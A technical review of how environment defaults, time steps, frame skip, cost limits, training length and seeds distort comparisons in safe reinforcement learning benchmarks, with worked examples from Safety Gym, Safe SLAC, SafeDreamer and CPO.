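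Skipping every other frame improved return on two of the five robots. Normalising observations was crucial on every robot except Hopper, but clipping the normalised values made little difference. How the algorithm treated time limits appeared not to matter. The version of the physics engine, MuJoCo, can also slightly alter how some of these robots behave, and the team stated that it used version 2.0.

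An algorithm that treats truncation at a time limit as termination wrongly assumes that no reward follows the cutoff, a problem Pardo and colleagues had analysed earlier. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspect that this did no harm in their tests because the limit was high, at 1,000 steps, so their result may not hold for shorter limits.

A simple calculation supports them. Suppose an agent earns a steady reward and the discount factor is 0.99. At $k$ steps before the cutoff, the share of the discounted future that lies beyond it is $0.99^k$. Averaged over an episode of $T$ steps, the share that the algorithm wrongly sets to zero is

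$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}0.99^{k}=\frac{99\,(1-0.99^{T})}{T}$$

This comes to about 10% for a 1,000-step episode and 36% for a 250-step episode. A finding that time limits are harmless at 1,000 steps is therefore weak evidence about tasks with a limit of 250, like those in *SCPO*. An algorithm that estimates future cost in this way would make the same error. It would underestimate cost near the cutoff and could learn to take risks late in the episode.

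Long frame skips can raise return considerably. In the Atari research that Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues review, agents got the best results in some games by skipping up to 180 frames, or three seconds of play at 60 frames per second. The original skip of four frames was meant only to save computation. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues also warn that in some tasks one unwarranted repetition "could be catastrophic". An experimenter who tunes frame skip for return might therefore choose a value that leaves the agent unable to react to a hazard, and reporting only the return would not reveal this.

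### The length of a time step

Besides using frame skip, experimenters can change how often an agent decides by changing the length of the time step, which varies between standard tasks. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2021) gives a range from 0.008 seconds for Hopper to 0.05 seconds for a double pendulum. Learning can fail with shorter steps, even though they allow finer control and the best possible agent should do at least as well with them.

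The reason lies in how policy gradient methods, a family that includes PPO, improve an agent. They add random variation to its actions and estimate from the results which changes would raise its return. Park and colleagues proved that in a task with enough randomness, the variance of that estimate is at least

$$\frac{Tc}{\delta\,\sigma_{\min}^{2}}$$

Here $T$ is the length of an episode in seconds, $\delta$ is the length of a time step, and $\sigma_{\min}^2$ is the smallest variance in the agent's choice of action. The constant $c$ is the least amount by which returns vary through chance in the environment. Halving the time step doubles the lower bound. Shortening the step from 0.05 to 0.008 seconds multiplies the bound by 6.25 if nothing else changes, and the agent then needs much more data to learn anything reliable.

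Short time steps also keep an agent near its starting point early in training. Independent random movements tend to cancel out, and they cancel more when there are more of them per second. For a robot moving randomly at a fixed speed, the typical distance from the starting point after a given time is proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$, so a step one quarter as long halves the distance. This could distort a safety metric, because a robot that hardly leaves its starting point may meet few hazards and build up little cost without having learned to avoid them.

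The paper's remedy is to have the agent choose an action together with a region of states, and repeat the action until the robot leaves that region. An unexpected push that moves the robot out of the region triggers a new decision at once, whereas ordinary frame skip would continue the action until the end of the repeat. On eight MuJoCo tasks, with and without added randomness, the method made performance mostly independent of the time step. The word "safe" in the method's name refers to the region in which repeating an action is acceptable. The problem has a reward and no cost, so this result is also about task performance.

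Benchmarks typically use 20 to 60 decisions per second and real robots 200 to 500, according to *ACERAC* (2021), which introduces another algorithm for short time steps. A ranking of algorithms at 20 decisions per second may not hold at 500, where learning is harder but the agent can react faster.

### One robot in three versions

Hopper is a one-legged simulated robot that earns reward by hopping forward. Two popular libraries, both built on MuJoCo, include it. In OpenAI Gym, the episode ends when the robot falls. The reward combines bonuses for staying upright and for speed with a small penalty for large forces at the joints. In the DeepMind Control Suite, the robot has an extra joint and the reward is between 0 and 1 at each step. A fallen robot earns no reward, but the episode continues until step 1,000.

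Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, trained three algorithms on the Gym and DeepMind versions of the environment for 500,000 steps, with 30 seeds each. SAC learns directly from experience, while MBPO and ALM also learn a model of how the environment responds. On the Gym version, MBPO and ALM matched or outperformed SAC. On the DeepMind version, SAC struggled and the other two earned no reward. The algorithm that looked best would therefore depend on which library a researcher used.

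With 30 seeds, luck is unlikely to explain the gap between the two libraries, but their versions of the task differ in body, reward and ending rule. To isolate the ending rule, Voelcker and colleagues also tested the Gym task without early termination, which gave the study its only strictly controlled comparison. SAC and ALM earned about the same return as before, and MBPO did worse. The ending rule therefore matters to only one of the three algorithms, and most of the gap between the libraries must come from something else.

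Voelcker and colleagues also tested DIAYN, an algorithm that receives no reward and tries to learn a set of skills that are easy to tell apart. In the original DIAYN paper, which used the Gym version, the robot learned a variety of hops and other movements. On the DeepMind version, it moved straight into one of several poses and stayed there. They attribute this to the missing termination, since poses are the simplest behaviours to distinguish if falling over has no consequence. That is plausible, but the change of robot could also have contributed.

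None of these experiments had a cost signal. The nearest thing to an unsafe event in Hopper is a fall, and ending the episode penalizes the fall by removing all later reward. Switching off early termination to get episodes of equal length, for example to make cost totals comparable, also removes that penalty. For some algorithms, this would change what the agent learns.

### Collisions and decision frequency

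In *Combining RL and IL using a dynamic, performance-based modulation over learning signals* (2024), the researchers trained policies to steer a wheeled robot, the Husky A200, to a target without hitting anything. One method learned partly from demonstrations and another partly from corrections, both at 5 decisions per second. The researchers then ran the same policies on a simulated Husky at 5 and at 50 decisions per second and counted the collisions. They tested eight independently trained policies per method for 500 episodes each. At 50 decisions per second, they raised the step limit from 400 to 4,000 to keep the time limit at 80 seconds.

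| Method | Collisions at 5 per second | Collisions at 50 per second | Return at 5 per second | Return at 50 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 8.1% | 5.5% | 34 | −172 |
| Corrections | 15.6% | 12.6% | 11 | −259 |

Collisions fell by about three percentage points for both methods, but return also fell sharply. The drop in return comes from how reward is counted, since the reward function subtracts points at most steps and a run at the higher rate has over four times as many steps. An evaluator who looked only at return would choose the setting with more collisions.

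The researchers think the higher rate helped because the Husky skids when it turns and a faster controller can correct the skid sooner. The effect is uncertain, though, because collision rates varied between the eight policies with a standard deviation of 7 to 10 percentage points, well above the average difference between the two rates. The same policies ran at both rates, so comparing each policy's two results would test the effect much more precisely, but the paper reports only averages and spreads.

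The step counts also suggest that the controller may have run at well below 50 decisions per second. An average run took 44 decisions at the lower rate, or about 9 seconds, and about 190 at the higher rate, which would be under 4 seconds. The robot's top speed is 1 metre per second in both cases, so quicker corrections are unlikely to have halved its travel time.

Changing the robot model had a larger effect than changing the decision rate. On an idealised robot that doesn't skid, with a slightly enlarged outline to compensate, the same policies collided in 3.8% and 9.8% of episodes at 5 decisions per second. The demonstration-trained policies did better in every condition, so neither setting reversed the ranking.

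### The missing experiments

*Utilizing Skipped Frames in Action Repeats via Pseudo-Actions* (2021) noted that there had been little research on action repeat, despite its popularity. Later work has partly filled that gap by studying its effect on return. The Husky test is almost the only one to examine safety, and it changed the rate only after training. A researcher who adopts a library's default frame skip also trains the agent with it, so the agent may learn to compensate, for instance by keeping further from obstacles.

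Some experiments change an environment setting without isolating its effect on safety. *Automated vehicle's behavior decision making using deep reinforcement learning* (2018) lengthened the time step of a driving simulation from 0.1 seconds to 1 second to speed up training. Both versions converged after about 800 episodes, and the authors took this as a sign that the method was feasible. But similar convergence doesn't establish that the two versions are equally safe, because a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 1.5 metres between decisions with the shorter step and 15 metres with the longer one. The longer step also applied to every other vehicle, so the traffic changed along with the agent's reaction time.

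*SPoRt* (2025) plots the probability of a violation against maximum episode length to help a designer choose a length for one task. It doesn't compare how published methods would rank at different lengths.

Without such experiments, nobody can say how large the behavioural effect typically is on a safety benchmark, or whether increasing frame skip usually affects results more by slowing reactions or by making learning easier.

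### Longer training and measured cost

There is better evidence on the training budget, because safe-learning papers sometimes report cost at more than one length. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* tested its two algorithms, AS-SAC and VT-MPO, on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. After 1 million steps, both had failed the limit on PointGoal and CarButton. The authors repeated those two tasks with 3 million steps:

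| Task and algorithm | Cost, 1 million steps | Cost, 3 million steps | Return, 1 million steps | Return, 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal, AS-SAC | 57.6 | 23.3 | 25.6 | 18.1 |
| PointGoal, VT-MPO | 59.6 | 30.3 | 15.6 | 17.7 |
| CarButton, AS-SAC | 311 | 4.0 | 0.1 | −1.6 |
| CarButton, VT-MPO | 303 | 58.8 | 15.5 | 0.8 |

Longer training reduced cost in every case, and AS-SAC went from failing both tasks to passing both. After 1 million steps, the two algorithms' costs had been almost the same.

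On PointGoal, AS-SAC lost about 30% of its return but still did the task. Its average of 23.3 is under the safety limit, but the confidence interval extends 11.4 above that average, so the true value could be over the limit. On CarButton, it is well under the limit with a negative return, which means the agent became safe without learning to press the right button.

These end-of-training averages leave out the cost accumulated during the extra training. If PointGoal episodes last 1,000 steps, as in Safety Gym, the extra 2 million steps amount to 2,000 episodes. At an average cost between 23.3 and 57.6 per episode, AS-SAC would have added roughly 47,000 to 115,000 to its total cost before passing.

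The longer runs covered only the paper's own algorithms. After 1 million steps on PointGoal, CPO had a cost of 32.8, far better than AS-SAC's 57.6. Comparing CPO's 32.8 with the 23.3 that AS-SAC reached after more training would reflect the difference in training steps as much as the difference in algorithms. The paper's main results table also lists the best algorithm from another library, which had a cost of 22.9 on PointGoal after 10 million steps. The table labels the number of steps, so readers can see the confound.

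*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) compares a full method with versions that lack one component. On the HalfCheetah robot, the full method trained for 500,000 steps and the reduced versions for 1 million. One reduced version earned a slightly higher return, 2,948 against 2,868, but the authors warn that the returns are not directly comparable because the training lengths differ. All versions kept the cost of their worst episodes within the limit of 25 on all three seeds, so the difference in training length affects the comparison of returns but does not change the safety result.

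A setting can also matter less to safety than the method does. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) enlarged the batch of data behind each CPO update by either running more copies of the environment at once or running each copy for longer between updates, with eight seeds per configuration. The second option lengthens the rollout, which is the experience collected before each update, but not the episode. With plain CPO, cost stayed above the limit of 25 under both options. With an added term that tightened the constraint during training, every configuration met the limit. The choice between the two options mainly affected reward, which was higher with more copies in most cases.

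## What published safe reinforcement learning papers set, change and leave out

Few researchers have measured how an environment setting affects cost, but published papers and code show how often such settings differ between the methods being compared. In one well-documented case, two later papers changed the settings of the Safe SLAC algorithm before using it as a baseline.

### Safe SLAC as a baseline

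*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) introduced Safe SLAC, a method for robots that see only camera images. Safe SLAC learns a model that predicts the next image, reward and cost, and trains the agent on the model's compact internal state. In tests on six Safety Gym tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and an action repeat of 2, it met the limit on nearly all of them. Its closest competitor was LAMBDA, introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022). LAMBDA learns several plausible models of the environment and trains the agent on the most pessimistic of their cost estimates. It used the same cost limit and action repeat as Safe SLAC.

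In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) presented an algorithm meant to bring cost close to zero. They reran Safe SLAC and LAMBDA with a cost limit of 2 and an action repeat of 4, and reported that one version of SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as LAMBDA at 94.3% lower cost. In *PIGDreamer*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same altered baselines. Their algorithm uses extra information, such as the exact positions of hazards, only during training.

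Both papers list the baselines' settings in an appendix, but they don't flag the same changes:

| Change to the baseline | SafeDreamer's appendix | PIGDreamer's appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Safe SLAC, action repeat 2 to 4 | Flagged as a change | Flagged as a change |
| Safe SLAC, cost limit 25 to 2 | Flagged as a change | New value only |
| Safe SLAC, training sequences 10 to 15 | Flagged as a change | New value only |
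| LAMBDA, action repeat 2 to 4 | New value only | Flagged as a change |
| LAMBDA, cost limit 25 to 2 | Flagged as a change | New value only |

PIGDreamer states in its appendix that it kept every original value except the action repeat, but its tables show other changes. To find them all, a reader has to compare the tables with the two original papers.

The experimenters chose these values and printed them, so they are not hidden defaults, but a reader of SafeDreamer's main results would still miss them. The main text refers readers to the appendix for the baselines' settings, and attributes Safe SLAC's failure to reduce its cost further to inaccuracies in its learned model. That may be right, but Safe SLAC was also running with a limit and an action repeat that its designers hadn't used.

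### Whether the changes help or hurt

The lower limit was necessary for a fair comparison. An agent trained to a limit of 25 has no incentive to go much below it, so if its cost were compared with that of an agent trained to a limit of 2, the difference would mostly reflect the limits. LAMBDA's original average costs ranged from 9.1 to 23.1 across its six tasks, so all six met the limit of 25 and none would meet a limit of 2.

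A cost limit of 2 suits SafeDreamer. Huang, Ji and colleagues found that all versions of their algorithm reliably converged to almost no cost at that limit in the camera tasks. With a limit of zero, small errors in the predicted cost could make every plan look unsafe. In the tasks that used sensor readings instead of images, they set SafeDreamer's limit to zero and left the baselines at 2, so SafeDreamer and the baselines again had different targets.

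They also varied the limit for SafeDreamer itself, in two tasks. A lower limit brought cost closer to zero, and in the first task it also tended to reduce reward. Safe SLAC would probably respond in the same direction, but it may cope less well because of how it adjusts its penalty on cost. After each training episode, it raises or lowers the penalty in proportion to the gap between the episode's cost and the limit. With a limit of 25, an episode that costs 52 raises the penalty by 27 units and an episode without cost lowers it by 25, so the two nearly cancel. With a limit of 2, the same episodes raise it by 50 units and lower it by only 2, so it would take 25 episodes without cost to offset the costly one. That could leave the agent too cautious to do its task.

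Hogewind and colleagues found that their results were sensitive to how fast the penalty changes, and they had to triple that rate to make the four-legged Doggo robot safer. They report the default rate as 2 × 10⁻⁶ in their text but 2 × 10⁻⁴ in their table, and both later papers list the value from the table. The rate is a setting of the agent, not the environment, but it could explain a poor result just as well as an environment setting could.

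The effect of the action repeat is harder to predict. Huang, Ji and colleagues justify the change by saying that, in their experience, it helped LAMBDA and their own algorithm, but they give no such evidence for Safe SLAC. With a repeat of 4, the agent makes 250 decisions in a 1,000-step episode instead of 500, which could make it safer or less safe. Safe SLAC discounts future cost by 0.995 per decision, so its planning horizon of about 200 decisions grows from 400 steps to 800. The longer training sequences probably help because, together with the higher repeat, they let the model learn from stretches of 60 steps instead of 20.

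Safe SLAC's cost model fits badly with a higher action repeat. Hogewind and colleagues sum the cost over the repeated steps, so a single decision can have a cost of 0, 1 or 2 at their setting and up to 4 at the later one, but their model predicts cost as a yes-or-no event. Unless the code converts the sum back to 0 or 1, the model can't represent how long the robot stayed in danger, and the mismatch grows as the repeat increases.

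The SafeDreamer paper leaves it to the released code to define how the costs of the four steps in each decision are combined. The rule matters because the cost limit is only 2. That limit allows two unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode if the code sums the four costs, but up to eight if it records a single 0 or 1 per decision.

It is therefore unclear whether the changes put Safe SLAC at a disadvantage overall. Hogewind and colleagues described their agent as safe in nearly every task, while Huang, Wang and colleagues report considerable violations by the altered version. Much of that reversal must come from the stricter limit, since a cost of 20 is within the original limit but exceeds the later one. Neither later paper reports a run that changed only the limit or only the action repeat, which would show how much each contributed to the rest of the reversal.

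### Settings across the four papers

The four papers report most of the settings that matter for cost, but scatter them between the main text, figure captions and appendices:

| Setting | LAMBDA | Safe SLAC | SafeDreamer | PIGDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action repeat | 2 (appendix) | 2 (main text) | 4 (appendix) | 4 (appendix) |
| Episode length | 1,000 (main text) | 1,000 if the library default applied | 1,000 (main text) | 1,000 (main text) |
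| Cost limit | 25 (appendix) | 25 (main text) | 2, or 0 for its own agent on sensor tasks (appendix) | 2 (appendix) |
| Training steps | 1 or 2 million, by task (main text) | 2 million on PointGoal2, also shown at 1 million (captions) | 2 million (caption) | 4 million (main text) |
| Seeds or runs | 5 (appendix) | 3 (main text) | 5 (main text) | 3 (caption) |

None of the papers mentions adding noise to the robots' actions, for which Safety Gym's default is zero.

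Settings also vary in later work. The 2026 papers *Stochastic Decision Horizons*, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* and *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* kept a limit of 25, but their seed counts ranged from three to eight.

Training length also differs within comparisons. On PointGoal2, a harder version of the goal-reaching task, Hogewind and colleagues trained Safe SLAC for 2 million steps and compared it with LAMBDA's published result after 1 million. They disclosed this in the caption and also plotted their own result at 1 million steps. Safe SLAC earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA at that point, but more after 2 million steps. With both results, readers can compare the algorithms at equal training length and see the effect of the extra training.

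As and colleagues gave their baselines far more training than LAMBDA. Following the protocol that Ray and colleagues set in 2019, they trained CPO and the two Lagrangian algorithms for 10 million steps on most tasks and 100 million on Doggo. The extra training favours the baselines in final performance, which makes LAMBDA's results more impressive, but it also complicates any comparison of cost rates. On PointGoal1, LAMBDA took roughly an eighth as many unsafe steps during training as TRPO-Lagrangian, even though its cost rate was slightly higher. LAMBDA's rate of 0.034 over 1 million steps gives 34,000 unsafe steps, while TRPO-Lagrangian's rate, which works out at about 0.029, gives about 285,000 over 10 million.

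The baselines also had better information, because their sensors detected objects through obstacles while LAMBDA relied on a camera. In PointPush1, where the robot pushes a box to a goal, the box blocks the camera's view, and LAMBDA hardly learned the task. When As and colleagues made the box partly transparent to test whether the blocked view was the cause, LAMBDA solved the task within the cost limit. An agent's success at a safety benchmark can therefore depend on how the software renders an object, although the difference here was in task performance, since LAMBDA had also met the cost limit with the solid box.

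PointPush1 has since changed in other ways. Huang, Ji and colleagues ran it in Safety-Gymnasium and gave the agent both forward and rear views. They describe agents learning to wedge themselves into a gap in the middle of the box. Safety Gym's source code builds the box as a plain cube, so the two libraries appear to use differently shaped boxes under the same task name. The difference between PIGDreamer's reward of 15.6 on this task and LAMBDA's original 0.3 therefore does not measure progress between the algorithms.

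### Defaults in the source code

Safety Gym's defaults are in one long list near the top of its main source file, *engine.py*. An episode lasts 1,000 environment steps. In each step, the simulator advances ten times with the same action, so Safety Gym has a frame skip of 10 even without a wrapper. The cost of each step is capped at 1 by default, so the total cost of an episode can't exceed 1,000.

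The action repeats in the papers multiply this built-in frame skip. With a repeat of 2 in Safety Gym, the agent makes one decision every 20 simulator steps. If Safety-Gymnasium kept the frame skip of 10, SafeDreamer's repeat of 4 means one decision every 40 steps.

Even careful authors can overlook a frame skip inside the environment. As and colleagues estimated that training LAMBDA for a million steps on a real Point robot would take roughly 30 minutes. The robot's simulator advances by 0.002 seconds at a time, so a million simulator steps take 33 minutes. But Safety Gym runs ten simulator steps per environment step by default, so the same training would take about five and a half hours. They also write that Safety Gym creates randomness by running a random number of simulator steps between observations, but that option is off by default. The timing error doesn't affect LAMBDA's measured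 costs, but it makes learning on a real robot look ten times faster than it would be.

Frame skips can also stack in Atari games, since the environment and the wrapper in Stable-Baselines3 both have a default frame skip of 4. If a researcher applies the wrapper and leaves the environment's own skip on, the agent acts once every 16 frames. At 60 frames per second, the gap between its decisions grows from 0.07 to 0.27 seconds, although both settings are 4. Libraries also differ in whether they end an episode by default when the player loses a life, which could distort a safety metric. If a benchmark counted deaths per episode in a game with three lives, an agent that always lost all three would score 3 in a library that continues the episode after a death and 1 in a library that ends it.

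Other defaults in Safety Gym matter mainly to people who build their own tasks, because the ready-made tasks already set these options. All constraints are off by default, and placing hazards in the arena doesn't turn them on. A robot could drive through hazards for a whole episode and finish with a cost of zero. The robot also can't sense hazards by default, so a designer who turned on the constraint but forgot the sensor would be testing whether a robot can avoid things it can't detect.

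Safety Gym's seeding can make repeated runs less independent than they seem. At every reset, it adds 1 to the seed and uses the result to generate the new layout. If a training script passes its seeds directly to the environment, runs with seeds 0 and 10 use the same initial layouts, ten episodes apart. Over 10,000 episodes, each run would share all but ten of its layouts with the other. The agents would still start with different networks and choose different actions, but comparing the runs would give little information about how results vary between sets of layouts.

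Libraries that build on Safety Gym add their own defaults. The wrapper in Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.environments.suite_safety_gym* (2020) cuts episodes off at step 999, one step early. Its developers did this because Safety Gym reports truncation at the time limit as termination, which they consider incorrect. The missing step hardly affects the total cost, but the change in how the episode ends can affect what the agent learns.

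OmniSafe supplied the code for several of SafeDreamer's baselines. By default, its function for wrapping an environment before training normalises observations, rewards and costs. Safety Gym's list of defaults has no equivalent, so the same algorithm can receive differently scaled inputs in the two libraries unless its configuration overrides OmniSafe's defaults. When an episode ends, OmniSafe also resets the environment automatically and returns the first observation of the next episode, storing the true final observation separately. A safety check that uses the returned observation would therefore examine the wrong episode at the last step.

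Some researchers don't use the official version of Safety Gym. According to its readme, *CAL*, the code for a paper on off-policy safe learning, follows the version in the repository of another algorithm, CVPO. Huang, Ji and colleagues also changed how the environment represents its state, following three earlier papers. Reproducing such a result requires the exact copy of the environment that was used, because versions of Safety Gym can differ in their defaults.

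### Constrained Policy Optimization from one benchmark to the next

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is among the most common baselines in safe reinforcement learning. In the 2019 Safety Gym results, it earned far more reward than the Lagrangian algorithms but was clearly unsafe. Following the 2019 protocol on six tasks, As and colleagues found the same pattern. CPO exceeded the cost limit of 25 in every task, and its excess cost averaged 39% of PPO's. TRPO-Lagrangian's averaged 5%, and it stayed within the limit in three tasks.

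The gap is much smaller in a later set of results. Huang, Wang and colleagues took scores for CPO and other algorithms from SafePO, the code that Ji and colleagues published with Safety-Gymnasium, also with a limit of 25. Three tasks appear in both sets:

| Task | CPO's share of PPO's excess cost, 2019 protocol | CPO's cost, SafePO | CPO's return, 2019 protocol | CPO's return, SafePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
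| CarGoal1 | 60% | 28.2 | 20.6 | 23.2 |
| PointButton1 | 34% | 29.8 | 9.7 | 6.8 |
| PointPush1 | 31% | 25.5 | 2.5 | 4.8 |

(The returns for the 2019 protocol follow from the ratios to PPO that As and colleagues report. Their cost figures don't allow the same conversion, so the two cost columns use different measures.)

In SafePO, CPO exceeds the cost limit by only 0.5 to 4.8 on these tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian, which stayed within the limit on all three under the 2019 protocol, now slightly exceeds it on CarGoal1 and PointButton1, with costs of 26.2 and 26.3. Its return is also now close to CPO's. On CarGoal1, it earned about a third of CPO's return under the 2019 protocol, but in SafePO it earned 22.2 to CPO's 23.2.

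CPO still fails on every task under Safety Gym's strict ranking rule. The result would be different if a reader applied to each SafePO task the tolerance for noise that Ray and colleagues allowed in their averages. On three of the four tasks that Huang, Wang and colleagues list, CPO exceeds the safety limit by less than the spread they report. On the fourth, PointPush1, it exceeds the limit by 0.5 and the reported spread is zero, as it would be for a single run. If a reader counts CPO as safe on these grounds, it becomes the safe algorithm with the highest average return among the four older algorithms in the table.

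Many things changed between the two sets of results:

- The library changed from Safety Gym to Safety-Gymnasium, with its modified robots and apparently a new box in PointPush1.
- The code for CPO itself changed, and PPO-Lagrangian had already landed on opposite sides of the limit in the old and new code.
- As and colleagues trained CPO for 10 million steps on these tasks. Huang, Wang and colleagues give the cost limit of the SafePO results but no separate training length or number of seeds.

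SafeDreamer reports results for a third version of CPO under the same name. Huang, Ji and colleagues took CPO from OmniSafe, lowered its cost limit to 2, and enlarged its neural networks from two layers of 64 units to four layers of 512. They say they used larger networks to make the comparison with their own algorithm fair, which is reasonable. But readers can't tell from the published results which of these differences made CPO look safer, or whether it was chance, given the small number of seeds.

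PIGDreamer's comparison with the SafePO scores has one more confound. Huang, Wang and colleagues disclose that their own agent had a cost limit of 2, while the older algorithms had a limit of 25. A looser limit leaves an algorithm freer to pursue reward, so PIGDreamer's higher average return, 14.5 against CPO's 11.3, is stronger evidence than it would be at equal limits, although CPO still earned more on CarGoal1. The comparison provides little evidence about cost, because the algorithms were trained to meet different limits. CPO's average cost of 28.3 was 13% over its limit. PIGDreamer's average of 6.0 was far lower but three times its own limit, which it exceeded on three of the four tasks.

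PIGDreamer's scores also vary within the paper. On CarGoal1, its average cost is 4.2 in the comparison with the older algorithms, 0.93 in a comparison with another way of using the extra information, and 0.43 in a test of one of its components. With a cost limit of 2, the agent fails in the first table and passes in the other two. On PointButton1, its average cost is 12.5 in one table and 2.01 in another. Training length, the choice of runs or the moment of testing could each explain these differences, but the tables don't show which does.

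## Seeds and repeated runs

Chance may also explain why PIGDreamer's average cost on the same task differed so much from table to table. Two training runs with identical settings rarely produce the same agent, and the difference can be large enough to move a method from one side of the cost limit to the other. Before attributing a gap between two safety scores to a default, a researcher needs to know how large a gap appears when the settings stay the same.

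### What a seed fixes

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare a learning algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat, and each trained agent to a single rat. Agents differ by nature, because their networks start from random weights, and by nurture, because each one has different experiences. Computers and language models add further randomness, and a seed controls only some of it:

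| Source | What varies | Does a seed fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Network initialisation | The weights before training | Yes, if the script seeds the machine-learning library |
| Action sampling | The actions an agent tries | Yes, if the script seeds the generator that draws them |
| Environment layout | Hazards, starting positions, traffic | Only if the script also seeds the environment and the environment uses that seed |
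| Hardware | Rounding and the order of parallel calculations | Not by itself |
| Language-model sampling | The words chosen at temperatures above 0 | Only if the provider accepts a seed |
| Model server | How the server groups requests and divides up the calculation | No |

Hardware matters because computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. A graphics processor does many additions in parallel, and their order can vary. A tiny difference may then alter one of the agent's decisions, which changes everything it experiences afterwards. For this reason, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) distinguish a run from a seed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*.

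With some software, fixing the seed is enough to reproduce a run. *GzDRL* (2026), which describes a deterministic training system for the Gazebo robot simulator, reports ten runs of a hovering task, all with the same environment seed. The learning curves coincided in the five runs that also used the same seed for the learning algorithm, and spread widely in the five that used different ones. The spread therefore came from the learning algorithm's seed alone.

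Tetteh and Fleming (2026) had more mixed results in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*. On a racing track where nothing incurs a cost, PPO-Lagrangian has no penalty to apply and should behave just like PPO. The two earned the same return, to two decimals, on each of three seeds. On a track with barriers, however, reruns with identical configurations gave different results. Across five pairs, return differed by as much as 47%, and in four pairs one run had more than twice the cost of the other at some point in training. The cluster had several GPU models, which may partly explain the differences.

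Two other simulators in the same study had seeding problems. Bullet Safety-Gym did not reproduce its starting positions when given the same seed. MetaDrive, a driving simulator, could draw new traffic at every reset regardless of the scenario's seed, and a MetaDrive instance that ran several episodes carried over some state between them. Tetteh and Fleming eventually stopped the traffic from changing at random and created a new instance for every test episode, after which repeated episodes matched exactly.

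In their earlier tests, which used random traffic, a shared simulator and fewer episodes, their method appeared to reduce catastrophic episodes on MetaDrive's medium level from 41% to 26%. Under the final protocol, the rate was 26% without the method and 28% with it. The trained agents differed too, so the test procedure may not explain the whole change.

### Different results from different groups of seeds

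The best-known demonstration comes from Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained TRPO on the simulated robot HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves differed so much that a standard statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016, as if the groups came from different algorithms. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so some splits will look significant by chance. But a researcher who runs only five seeds per method can't tell whether those seeds give typical results. The experiment measured return, so it is evidence about task performance.

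Agarwal and colleagues measured the problem on a larger scale by running five algorithms 100 times each on a benchmark of 26 Atari games with limited training. Most papers using this benchmark reported three or five runs, so they repeatedly drew small subsets of their own runs to see what such papers might have reported. The median game score varied so much that reliable comparisons needed about 50 to 100 runs. One algorithm, DER, was probably better than another, OTR, although the published scores ranked OTR higher.

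Their main recommendation was to report an interval with every score. A bootstrap interval uses the available runs to represent all possible runs. For each game, the software randomly draws as many runs as there were originally, allowing repeats, and then recalculates the overall score. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. This works for cost as well as reward. With only three runs, though, the intervals were too narrow, and a bootstrap can never include a kind of failure that none of the runs showed.

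Agarwal and colleagues also recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. It gives a steadier estimate of typical performance but is a poor safety metric. If seven of eight trained agents have a cost of 5 and the eighth has a cost of 500, the interquartile mean is 5.

### How widely cost varies

Safe reinforcement learning papers usually report an average over a handful of seeds, and the few that list each seed show large differences. On Tetteh and Fleming's hardest racing track, three PPO-Lagrangian runs finished training with costs of 20, 43 and 104, so whether the algorithm met the cost limit of 25 depended on the seed. None of the agents completed even the first stage of the route, and low cost mostly meant the car had not gone far. On MetaDrive's medium level, five agents trained with the same algorithm had average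 costs of 17, 193, 203, 214 and 255.

Comparisons between methods can depend on the seed. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two methods in five environments with three seeds each. One method had the lower cost on all three seeds in two environments, but on only two of the three seeds in the other three environments.

An average over seeds can hide one agent with a very high cost. If nine trained agents have a cost of 5 and the tenth has a cost of 180, the average is 22.5, which passes a limit of 25. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar case, with costs scaled so that the limit is 1. On the DroneRun task, its method had an average cost of 0.68 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.18, and the paper's table marks it as safe. Because costs can't be negative, a standard deviation that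 large means that two agents had costs close to zero and the third had a cost of about 2.04, roughly twice the limit.

The researchers repeated the comparison with six seeds, including the original three, and concluded that the method was stable. DroneRun's average cost of 0.74 was still within the limit. On another task, DroneCircle, the average cost fell from 0.23 to 0.02. If the original three results had stayed the same, the six-seed average would have been at least 0.115. Either some of the original seeds gave lower costs when repeated or the table contains an error.

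*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* reports that CPO's cost on PointGoal1 averaged 19 over all episodes, which is within the limit, but 139 over the worst tenth of them.

### Many episodes from one agent

Testing a trained agent for another thousand episodes takes much less compute than training another agent, so researchers tend to have many episodes and few seeds. The extra episodes measure each agent more precisely but provide little information about the training method, just as timing one rat in a maze a thousand times provides little information about its subspecies. *Let's Play Again* (2019) calls an agent with a particular training seed a "seeded model", to keep its variability separate from that of the method.

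The standard formula for the variance of an average makes the difference clear. Suppose a researcher trains $S$ agents and tests each for $E$ episodes. If $\tau^2$ is the variance between agents and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between episodes of the same agent, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average})=\frac{\tau^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma^2}{SE}$$

More episodes shrink only the second term. With one trained agent, the uncertainty about the method never falls below $\tau^2$, however long the test.

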